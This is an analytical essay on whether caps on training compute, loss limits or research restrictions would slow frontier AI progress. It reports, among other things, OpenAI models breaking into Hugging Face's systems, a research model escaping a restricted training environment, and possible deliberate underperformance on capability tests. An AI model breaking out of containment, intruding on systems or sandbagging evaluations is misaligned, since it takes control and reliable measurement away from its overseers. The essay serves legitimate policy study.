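With r at 10, a follower with a tenth of the compute would be a year behind. A lag of three months corresponds to a k of only about 1.8, or 1.3 if r is 3. Either Moonshot's final run had more than half the effective size of the closed model's, or something else shortened its lag, such as better methods or help from the leader's outputs. A fairly large run is plausible, since Anthropic used less than 10²⁶ FLOP for most of its 2026 models, and Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as V3. Unlike developers under a cap, Moonshot has not had to work with a fixed amount of compute.

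Some of that compute came from outside China, where Chinese laboratories could rent Nvidia chips in data centres. A US rule restricted this from 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that advanced chips now need a licence if they are used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to overseas chips entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

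If each release brings the same improvement as before, this would halve Moonshot's pace of improvement. But this is only a forecast, and it comes from a company with an interest in how the rule is applied. Losing rented chips would shrink Moonshot's experiments as well as its final training runs, so the forecast is more relevant to a limit on total compute than to a cap on single runs.

### The advantage of having a leader to follow

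DeepSeek-R1 is an example of how a laboratory can benefit from the leaders' exploration. OpenAI showed in September 2024 that reinforcement learning on long written-out reasoning could greatly improve a model. DeepSeek still had to work out how to do it, but well before it released R1 four months later, it knew the effort was likely to succeed. Followers save even more work when a method is published, since they only need to confirm that it works.

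Laboratories with restricted compute may also train on a stronger model's answers. DeepSeek improved V3's reasoning this way, using text generated by an internal version of R1. American companies accuse Chinese laboratories of doing the same with American models. Moonshot replies that Kimi K3's gains came from its own work, including a new optimiser and a new form of attention (佘, 2026, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*). 佘 considers Kimi K3.1 Pro the clearest counterexample to the accusation, since Moonshot released it after the American companies had tightened their defences. The timing gives this view some support, but Moonshot could have used answers collected earlier, and one model is not enough to tell how much such data contributed to its predecessors.

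If a pause applied to every laboratory, those behind the frontier could keep using all these advantages until they caught up. But the leaders would have no stronger model to copy, and they couldn't learn which ideas work from other laboratories' results. A narrowing gap between Chinese and American models is therefore not evidence that the best models would keep improving.

The methods that restricted laboratories invented are better evidence. DeepSeek's latent attention and load balancing were new, and so was Moonshot's remedy for the instability it encountered while preparing Kimi K2. The laboratories had no published answers to copy, and they solved these problems using test runs far below 10²⁶ FLOP. Some of the problems arose because the laboratories were building models larger than any they had trained before. Researchers under a cap would be just as able to solve such problems but would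 encounter fewer of them until larger runs resumed.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI's own pauses might seem a closer test, since they affected a frontier laboratory. The first followed an incident in July, when its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then let individual projects resume as it secured them. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published the statement.

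Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and product work continued during the pause. OpenAI mentions no halt to pretraining. Its restrictions went further than a compute cap in one respect, because they stopped even small experiments involving capable models with tools. OpenAI acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research" but does not say which projects it delayed or what its researchers achieved in the meantime.

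The second pause was broader. On 20 September a research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in internet address filtering, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Some of the company's effort went into security. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published three weeks after training resumed, describes new offline environments and large-scale attempts by its strongest models to break out of them. Little is publicly known about work on training methods during those eleven days.

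The models OpenAI released afterwards can't fill this gap. GPT-6 Astra was on the market by 11 September, but its development was already far advanced when the August pause began. Sam Altman said at the time that a new model was still coming soon and that the pause would affect later releases (刘, 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*). Other causes of delay are also hard to rule out. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) mentions runaway costs and a shortage of compute as possible motives for the slowdown. By September, demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Rival companies did not pause, so OpenAI could also keep learning from their releases.

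The pauses lasted about 25 days in total, which is too short to show whether algorithmic progress continued, even with full records. If algorithmic efficiency normally improves by a factor of 3 to 10 a year, 25 days of uninterrupted research would raise it by 8 to 17 per cent. Outsiders could not detect a gain of that size, or its absence, by comparing models released months apart and trained with different amounts of compute.

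## Progress through data, reinforcement learning and inference

Under a cap on pretraining, developers could still improve their training text, run more reinforcement learning on existing models, and have those models reason for longer or use tools. Researchers developed many of these methods in runs far below the frontier. It is less certain how much the methods can improve models if nobody may pretrain a stronger base model.

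### Better training text

In experiments by Patel and Han, better training text cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0 between 2019 and 2025, compared with 3.7 for better model recipes. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had upvoted. By 2025, public datasets such as UltraFineWeb drew on scrapes of the whole internet. Their makers chose what to keep with a classifier, a small model trained to recognise text that improves other models.

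The gains from better text and from a better recipe were mostly independent. The sum of one effect for the text and one for the recipe explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores. A developer under a cap could therefore improve its text without waiting for a new architecture.

Researchers can compare datasets with small experiments. In *DataDecide*, comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the better of two datasets about 80 per cent of the time. Patel and Han also report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks automated researchers could have found many past improvements in data simply by training models on different text and comparing the results.

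Patel and Han argue that new recipes did matter, mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable, because they kept training stable and stopped memory from running out as models grew. That benefit would matter little while a cap held the size of runs constant, and would return when larger runs resumed.

### Why filtering helps less in larger runs

Patel and Han also doubt that the gains from data persist in large models. A small model can store little, so poor text crowds out something useful, whereas a large one may have room for both. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large run has to repeat it.

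The filtered dataset DCLM-Baseline contains 3.8 trillion tokens, about 1 per cent of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. At the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens, or about five passes over that dataset. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP needs about 180 trillion, or nearly 50 passes. Earlier research found diminishing returns after about four passes. Frontier developers also use far more text per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio recommends, up to 100 times as much according to Patel and Han. At 100 times the ratio, the 10²⁶ FLOP run would also need about 180 trillion tokens.

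Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether large models need filtered training data. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions, and trained models of several sizes on the raw sample and each filtered version for many passes. For models with 15 million parameters, most filtered versions beat the raw text however long training lasted, but for models with 330 million or more, the raw text eventually beat all five.

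Larger models benefited even from web documents whose words the researchers had shuffled into random order. Adding these documents hurt the smallest model, but after about 11 billion tokens of training, a model with 330 million parameters did better with most of the shuffled additions than without them. Shuffled documents still show which words tend to occur together, and larger models seem able to use that information without losing the ability to write words in order.

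The compute needed for raw text to beat filtered text rises steeply with the size of the collection. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass over the 670-million-token sample before raw text beat text filtered with RefinedWeb, which keeps 13 per cent of the tokens. It needed about three passes over 2 billion tokens and ten over 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extend the trend to 240 trillion tokens and predict that raw text would beat filtered text at around 10³⁰ FLOP. This is a long extrapolation, to a collection 24,000 times larger than any they tested, and they did not test mixture-of-experts models, synthetic data or post-training.

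If the forecast is roughly right, filtering would still be worthwhile under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 10,000 times lower. Researchers also continue to find better filters. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion tokens chosen by a new filter performed significantly better than models trained on the same amount of randomly chosen text.

A shortage of text is a smaller problem under a cap than without one. Patel and Han worry that pretraining progress could stall if developers run out of good text and synthetic data cannot replace it. A run of fixed size does not need more text each year, and existing models could keep generating synthetic data during a pause.

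### What reinforcement learning needs from a base model

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each problem and a program scores them, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training software then calculates the advantage of each attempt:

advantage = score − average score of all attempts at that problem

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all attempts fail or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

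*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used 16 attempts per problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that the 16 attempts include both successes and failures is 1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance that the model learns from the problem |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
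| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 81% |

More attempts can partly make up for a weak base model. At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, about 700 attempts give an even chance of at least one success. More attempts don't help if the model has no chance of solving a problem, although training on easier problems may enable it to solve some harder ones.

During a pause, developers could still apply reinforcement learning to today's strongest base models, and one such run can take much less compute than pretraining. DeepSeek used 100,000 chip-hours for the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1. Khatri and colleagues put this at 3.75 per cent of the model's pretraining compute. At that ratio, the compute for one pretraining run would be enough for about 27 reinforcement learning runs on the same base model.

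Developers have since used much more compute for reinforcement learning. OpenAI used more than ten times as much for o3 as for o1, its first reasoning model. If reinforcement learning starts at 3.75 per cent of pretraining compute, one tenfold increase brings it to more than a third, and a second takes it well past pretraining. After that, it can grow only as fast as a developer's total supply of compute. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports that Epoch AI found performance has so far risen by about the same amount each time reinforcement learning compute is multiplied by a given factor. If that continues, progress from scaling reinforcement learning will slow when the rapid growth in its compute ends, with or without a pause.

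Developers also need good problems and reliable ways to score the answers, which take a lot of human work to produce. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Its staff could repair and extend these environments during a pause without training a larger base model.

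### Predicting long reinforcement learning runs

To find out whether short runs predict long ones, Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They described the share of held-out problems that a model solves with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the share of problems solved at the start, A is the ceiling on that share, C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply performance rises. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run and accurately predicted performance over the next 50,000. They also accurately predicted a larger mixture-of-experts model's performance at 45,000 chip-hours from its first 16,000.

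Even if the chips ran at their full 16-bit speed throughout, the longest run used less than 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under one hundredth of a 10²⁶ FLOP cap. The team compared most methods in runs of 16,000 chip-hours or less. Such research could continue well within a cap on frontier training.

Short tests can still favour the wrong method. Allowing the model to write up to 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the highest performance it could reach. Small batches also looked better at first but worse later. Curve fitting revealed these reversals before the runs ended, provided the researchers ignored roughly the first 1,500 chip-hours, when progress was hard to predict.

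These forecasts cover only a doubling or tripling of compute within a single run on a single model. Khatri and colleagues leave a scaling law that also covers model size and pretraining compute to future work. A developer could therefore choose a good reinforcement learning method for its existing model during a pause and still be unsure how well it would work on a much stronger base model after the pause.

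The size of the base model made a large difference. The mixture-of-experts model, which uses 17 billion parameters per token, passed the final performance of the 8-billion-parameter model with one sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The comparison covers only two models, which also differed in design, so it cannot show how much reinforcement learning compute additional pretraining can replace in general.

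The curve also shows how a fixed base model limits progress. With B at 2, close to the value fitted for the team's best recipe, a model has made 90 per cent of its possible gain when compute reaches three times C_mid, and 99 per cent at ten times. After that, more compute on the same problems adds almost nothing, so developers would need harder problems or methods with a higher ceiling. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling in one test from 0.52 to 0.61 by calculating the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers.

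### How much capability can rise at the same loss

OpenAI's models have made large gains without much change in pretraining loss. In Kaplan's comparison, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss but score 127, 142.5 and 149. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, with scores of 130, 133 and 140.

Epoch AI found that the best score on the public version of the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. At those rates, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals about a year and a half of recent frontier progress, or more than three and a half years of progress without reasoning training.

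*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Some of the difference comes from o3 reasoning for longer before it answers, and OpenAI may have built o3 on a newer base model, GPT-4.1. Reinforcement learning alone therefore added fewer than 22 points to GPT-4o. The difference is still good evidence that developers can improve a model greatly while its ability to predict text stays the same.

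Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that OpenAI's later flagship model, GPT-5, used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because the company concentrated on post-training a smaller model. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic's figure of less than 10²⁶ FLOP for most of its 2026 models also includes reinforcement learning, although a commenter there notes that the most capable ones may be exceptions.

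Capability could keep rising even if pretraining stood still. Ivanov found that, at a fixed perplexity, open-weight models still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models did overall. If the leading closed models behave the same way, Ivanov concludes, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. Given the uncertainty in the estimate, progress could continue at anywhere from 35 to 75 per cent of its normal pace.

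This estimate could be too high for a pause that covers every laboratory, because developers of open-weight models may have trained on answers from stronger closed models. It could also be too low, because laboratories that could not improve their base models would move people and chips to post-training.

Gains from reinforcement learning may also explain part of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. In late 2026, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) observed that OpenAI's pace of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic's speedup might be the same benefit from reinforcement learning, arriving later. METR attributes most of it to AI assistance with research. If nostalgebraist is right, that assistance has contributed less than METR thinks, and a cap on pretraining would not restrict one of the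 main causes of recent progress.

Pretraining still matters. GPT-4.5 had little of the reasoning training that improved o3, yet its stronger base put it 10 points above GPT-4o. Cotra and Denain measured a faster fall in OpenAI's loss, which also suggests that developers have recently gained a good deal from better base models. A cap would remove some of those gains, along with the extra benefit of applying reinforcement learning to a stronger base.

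### Longer reasoning and tools

A model can also do better if it uses more compute during inference, when it answers. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 how much extra pretraining would have been needed to match the gains from reasoning. They fitted a curve to the compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much compute a GPT model would need to match a reasoning model's score. Matching o1 on a set of difficult science questions would take about nine times the compute of GPT-4o. Across several models and tests, the gain was around 10×, with a range of 1× to 100×.

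Users could switch extended thinking on or off in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which made it possible to separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer thinking. Ho and Berg assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with additional reasoning training, and found that training and thinking contributed about equally. If the total gain were 10×, each would contribute roughly 3×.

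Extended thinking multiplied the number of tokens in an answer by 10 to 20. If the second threefold gain required the same increase again, answers would be 100 to 400 times as long as without extended thinking. A cap on training would allow this, and a laboratory might pay for it on an important research problem, but it would be too slow and expensive for most customers.

Reasoning also helps with some tasks much more than others. Models showed essentially no improvement on about 10 per cent of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined. They gained most on mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check answers, and little on creative writing or guessing where a photograph was taken. Progress during a pause could be similarly uneven.

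Tools and better ways of using a model have a longer history. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed existing methods for improving finished models and estimated the compute-equivalent gain of each. Most gains exceeded 5×, and the additional training usually took less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. The table gives four examples.

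| Method | Gain on some benchmarks | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20× | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Writing out the steps of a solution | Over 9× | None | 10× |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a second model | Over 26× | 0.05% | 200× |
| Learning from a larger model's explanations | About 10× | 2.5% | Unchanged |

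With the first method, a model with 6.7 billion parameters beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. Such gains are specific to certain tasks, and Davidson and colleagues could not tell how much the methods would achieve together. Developers have also built many of these methods into their products since 2023, so they could not get the same gains again during a pause.

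Many of these methods became effective only when models were large enough. Small models, for example, gain little from writing out their reasoning steps. This size requirement would not limit work on known methods during a pause, because today's models are far larger than those in the review.

### Why distillation does not advance the frontier by itself

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the output of a stronger "teacher" model. For a reasoning model, the teacher writes solutions to many problems and the student learns to predict them token by token. Developers often keep only the solutions whose final answer is correct, a filter described in *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning* (2025). The student avoids most of the work of discovery because it learns from successful solutions without making the failed attempts that came before them.

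This is one reason why the compute needed to match an existing model can fall quickly. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that it fell by 16× to 60× a year between 2023 and 2025, including gains from post-training. If that continued through a two-year pause, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP using between 3 × 10²² and 4 × 10²³ FLOP. The pace might drop, however, because stronger teacher models would stop appearing.

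Distillation puts existing capability into a smaller model that is cheaper to run, but it gives the student no examples of how to solve problems that the teacher cannot. Even a perfect copy of the world's best model would only equal it, so the company that owns that model would need another method to make a better one.

A student model can surpass its teacher if the developer adds something the teacher lacks, such as a reliable way to check answers. Suppose a teacher solves a problem once in a hundred attempts and the developer trains the student only on the correct solution. The student may then solve similar problems more often than the teacher did. The improvement comes from selecting correct answers, as in reinforcement learning, so the teacher must still succeed occasionally.

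A student model can also outperform its teacher because it has a stronger base model. DeepSeek trained V3 partly with a version of R1 that it had built on an older base model, DeepSeek-V2.5. V3 could learn that version's reasoning while keeping the benefits of its own pretraining. During a pause, a laboratory could likewise develop reasoning skills on a small model, where experiments take less compute, and then teach them to its largest existing model. It could also save the best solutions and use them to train the first larger base model after the pause, so progress in reinforcement learning would add to the algorithmic overhang.

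## How the terms of a pause change the outcome

Governments or laboratories could define a pause in at least four ways. They could cap the compute of a single run, cap the loss or measured capability of the finished model, cap the total compute a company uses to make models more capable, or restrict the research itself. Each restriction applies at a different stage between an idea and a finished model. The table assumes that everyone complies.

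| Terms | Discovery | Small tests | Confirmation | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on one run | Free | Free | Free up to the cap | Immediate, in runs up to the cap |
| Cap on loss or capability | Free | Free | Only with models inside the limit | Cheaper models; under a loss cap, also better post-training |
| Cap on capabilities compute | Slower, with less compute for AI researchers | Fewer | Far fewer, since large tests use most compute | Possible, at the expense of experiments |
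| Research restrictions | Illegal for general capabilities | Illegal | Illegal | Known methods only |

A cap on the size of single training runs has no effect until a developer wants to exceed it. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that many of the company's 2026 models used far less than 10²⁶ FLOP. If a developer's largest run took 10²⁵ FLOP and its runs grew by 4.2× a year, a cap of 10²⁶ would not bind for about 19 months. If its methods improved by 3× a year, they would by then be almost six times as efficient as when the cap took effect, and the developer could keep improving its models at the permitted size. Such a cap would slow AI progress much on its own only if most future gains depended on runs above it, either because the methods work only at that scale or because developers can't trust them without testing them there.

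### A limit on loss

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed a different kind of limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities, without knowing what they will be, once log-perplexity on OpenAI's measure falls to between about 0.68 and 0.70. Pachocki also expects current ways of auditing a model's alignment to become less reliable. Developers would therefore agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it, which might include a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

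OpenAI's unreleased November model had already reached 0.732. At the pace Cotra and colleagues measured for the period after February 2026, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. A first limit at the upper end of that range would start to constrain OpenAI early in 2027.

Unlike a compute cap, a loss limit permits less training compute as methods improve. Suppose a run of 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods just reaches the limit. Once researchers have made the methods four times as efficient, a run of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP reaches it, and the developer may not train anything larger with those methods. Researchers can still measure the gain by comparing how much compute the old and new methods need to reach the same permitted loss, but they can't check whether the gain holds at lower losses. The gap between the largest permitted test and the first large run after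 the pause therefore grows as methods improve.

The unused efficiency is an algorithmic overhang, which Larsen and colleagues consider a serious weakness of the proposal. Companies would still have reason to look for better pretraining methods, since each would want to be ready when the limit loosened. If a company then broke the agreement, or the developers relaxed it, capability could return to near its original trend. Post-training gains reduce the problem a little because developers could use them at once, but a limit on overall capability would leave them unused too.

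Kaplan replied on 4 December that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as a basis for a limit. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), one is that loss misses reinforcement learning, so a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Faisal quotes Kaplan's general point that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A limit could also push companies towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Lorica adds that Anthropic thinks laboratories might use the time to find better ways to train.

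Kaplan's other objection is that developers could easily make the number worse without making the model worse. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never writes the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. A developer could more subtly train a model to put 5 per cent of its probability on nonsense tokens, then use software to discard those tokens whenever anyone uses the model. This would raise the loss by −ln 0.95, or about 0.051, equivalent to about four months of OpenAI's recent progress.

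Auditors could look for such tricks in the training code and data, and could train the model a little further to bring out ability that the developer had hidden. Honest changes are harder to judge, and a company might have good reasons to adopt a new tokenizer or to stop training its models purely to predict the next token. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more pieces than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. For example, a model with a loss of 0.60 per token at three characters per token has a loss of 0.20 per character, so it predicts text less well than a model with a loss of 0.70 per token at four characters per token, which is 0.175 per character. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is easy, and Ivanov did adjust for it when comparing 19 open-weight models.

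Larsen and colleagues favour the limit despite these problems. It would delay dangerous capabilities, and they think an overhang makes a delay harmful only if faster progress later outweighs the time gained. The limit could also last or loosen gradually, so developers might never use the overhang all at once. Auditors would probably notice blatant gaming, and the companies could then amend the rule. A first common standard could also be extended, for instance with limits on post-training. Larsen and colleagues would support the proposal much more strongly if it restricted research on pretraining methods as well as the training runs.

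A loss limit covers efficiency gains whether or not they depend on scale, so the dispute over scale does not change its immediate effect. But the limit rests on the assumption that further progress needs better base models. Larsen and colleagues think that today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems without crossing the limit. Ivanov estimates that a loss cap could at most halve the pace of progress, which suggests that even if progress stays gradual, the limit would only slow it.

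Kaplan would track three things besides loss: the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the laboratories would check the figures. A capability score would have caught o3, but a company might train its models to do badly on the test. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) argues that auditors could probably detect this by training the models on AI research tasks and reviewing the company's work for signs of deliberate underperformance.

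### A limit on research compute

Limits on finished models leave researchers free to keep collecting better methods. Zach Stein-Perlman made this objection in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. The comment added that if China stole the accumulated methods, the pause would probably end suddenly. Stein-Perlman would prefer limits on the compute that companies use for research.

Larsen and Dean worked out such a scheme in November 2026. Each company would log every job on its chips and use AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. It would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would verify them. Capabilities work includes running experiments, generating or filtering data, training better models, and using AI systems internally for any of these purposes. Research that improves both safety and capability counts as capabilities work.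 In their example, a company reduces capabilities research from 64 to 19 per cent of its compute and raises the share used to serve customers from 19 to 51 per cent.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap on capabilities work from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration in which AI systems improve their successors) by a year. The estimate assumes that the cap takes effect then and that companies comply with it. Larsen and Dean are not very confident in any detail of their plan, and they think a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking control. They want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

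A simple calculation gives a delay of about the same length. Suppose a company uses 64 per cent of its compute for capabilities research, as in the illustration, and its total compute quadruples every year. If it cuts that share to 15 per cent, its research compute will return to its old level in about a year. If total compute only doubled every year, this would take about two years. Under a fixed percentage, the company therefore reaches a given amount of research compute later, but is not permanently limited to less. Human researchers would keep working throughout, so capabilities might be delayed by less than compute.

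The immediate slowdown depends on how much of the research AI does. In Tadepalli's formula, cutting experiment compute from 64 to 15 reduces the pace to 52 per cent of its former level if labour stays the same. But the cap also covers the compute used to run AI researchers. If effective labour fell in the same proportion as compute, the pace would drop to 23 per cent. A cap on single runs reduces neither experiment compute nor labour.

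The scheme would not necessarily shrink the largest run. OpenAI's final training runs took 9.6 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024. If a cap cut research and development from 64 to 15 per cent of total compute, the company could keep its final runs the same size by giving them 41 per cent of the reduced amount. Its other research would then have less than a sixth of its former compute. A company that believed its best methods worked only at scale might accept this, while one that relied on many small trials would probably train a smaller model instead.

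The scheme slows research whether gains appear in small runs or large ones, but only if people cannot easily substitute for compute. Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate is that they can.

Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that when the cap on research compute ends, companies could move compute back to capabilities research and cause a spike in progress, although fewer unused methods would have accumulated than under a limit on finished models. This difference also matters for theft. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, since they would have less capable models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. The argument about algorithms holds only if the terms slow research, as a cap on research compute would. Under a loss limit, there could be as much to steal as before.

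The August proposals also include a much stricter version that would require companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers or leave it idle. That would stop even small training experiments. Companies could still prepare by generating data before the rule began, and human researchers could keep making models cheaper to run. As a longer-term alternative, the AI Futures Project suggests minimum shares of compute, for example 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety research. To stop companies from using the customers' share to advance their own models, it would forbid them to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data.

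Regulators would also need to stop companies from labelling capabilities research as safety work. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that cheated would then pay for research that also benefited its competitors. But publication would also give any useful methods to developers outside the pause.

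### Restrictions on the research itself

In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting the development of more capable AI, published a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. According to Forethought, the draft recommends capping training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that DeepSeek used for V3. MIRI also wants to ban research that would make AI more capable, though it admits this may be "controversial and normally a bad idea". It reasons that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so a fixed limit would permit steadily more dangerous models.

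A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would not by itself prevent discoveries. None of the 36 innovations in Barnett's 2025 catalogue needed that much compute in its first paper. The limit also would not necessarily stop reinforcement learning on existing large models, unless the rules counted the compute used in their original pretraining or set a separate limit for later training.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how such an agreement could fail. Governments would bring all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and check that nobody used them for forbidden training. Better methods would let developers train a dangerous model within the legal limit, so governments would have to lower the limit. Eventually developers could also train one on a cluster too small for inspectors to find. Barnett thinks controlling compute would probably be infeasible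 if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train such a model.

How soon this might happen depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, and Barnett cites estimates of 3× to 60× a year. The table adds 10×, the Epoch AI essay's best guess, and 1.9×, Forethought's figure for progress with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. It assumes, for illustration, that a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train with present methods. The last two columns leave out memory limits and assume each H100 runs at 40 per cent of its peak speed.

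| Fall in required compute per year | Years until training fits within 10²⁴ FLOP | Until ten H100s could do it in a year | Until one H100 could |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9× | 10.8 | 14.0 | 17.6 |
| 3× | 6.3 | 8.2 | 10.3 |
| 10× | 3.0 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| 60× | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

The bottom row is probably too pessimistic for a model nobody has built yet, since the 60× figure measures how quickly developers catch up with existing models. The times in the last two columns may also be too short in every row, because methods whose gains grow with scale would help least on a handful of chips. But developers might train a model across many small clusters, each legal. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data traffic.

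Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Inspectors could track leading researchers and regularly interview them about their work. Fairly few people can advance the frontier, so a government that recruited many of them for a secret programme might attract attention. But researchers could move to a country that refused to cooperate, and states might not let inspectors into classified programmes. Monitoring researchers would also achieve much less once AI systems can do the research themselves.

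Barnett rates hidden chips as difficult to deal with and algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. This difference is a strong argument for restricting research early, if research bans work at all. Training a model is also easier to control than its use. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a copy can run on a few, and no government could easily prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

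A narrower kind of rule would slow discovery by restricting the AI systems that help with research, without banning any experiments. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The faster models improve, the further behind a nine-month-old model is, so this rule slows development most when AI is accelerating it most. A fixed cap on research compute, by contrast, causes most of its delay at lower capability levels. Faisal reports that Kaplan supports a related idea from Amodei, in which a company would wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research.

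### Whether a firm compute cap makes research bans unnecessary

Forethought disputes part of the reasoning behind MIRI's draft. If most past gains depended on scale, the 3×-a-year figure overstates how fast methods would improve under a fixed cap on training runs. The cap would then remain effective for longer, so governments would have less need to ban and monitor research.

A fixed compute cap would weaken substantially more slowly if methods improved by 1.9× a year rather than 3×, but it would still weaken. To keep a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP equally strict after three years, governments would have to lower it to about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP at the slower rate and about 4 × 10²² at the faster one. Nobody knows whether the slower rate, which is Forethought's and comes almost entirely from the switch to Transformers, would apply during a pause.

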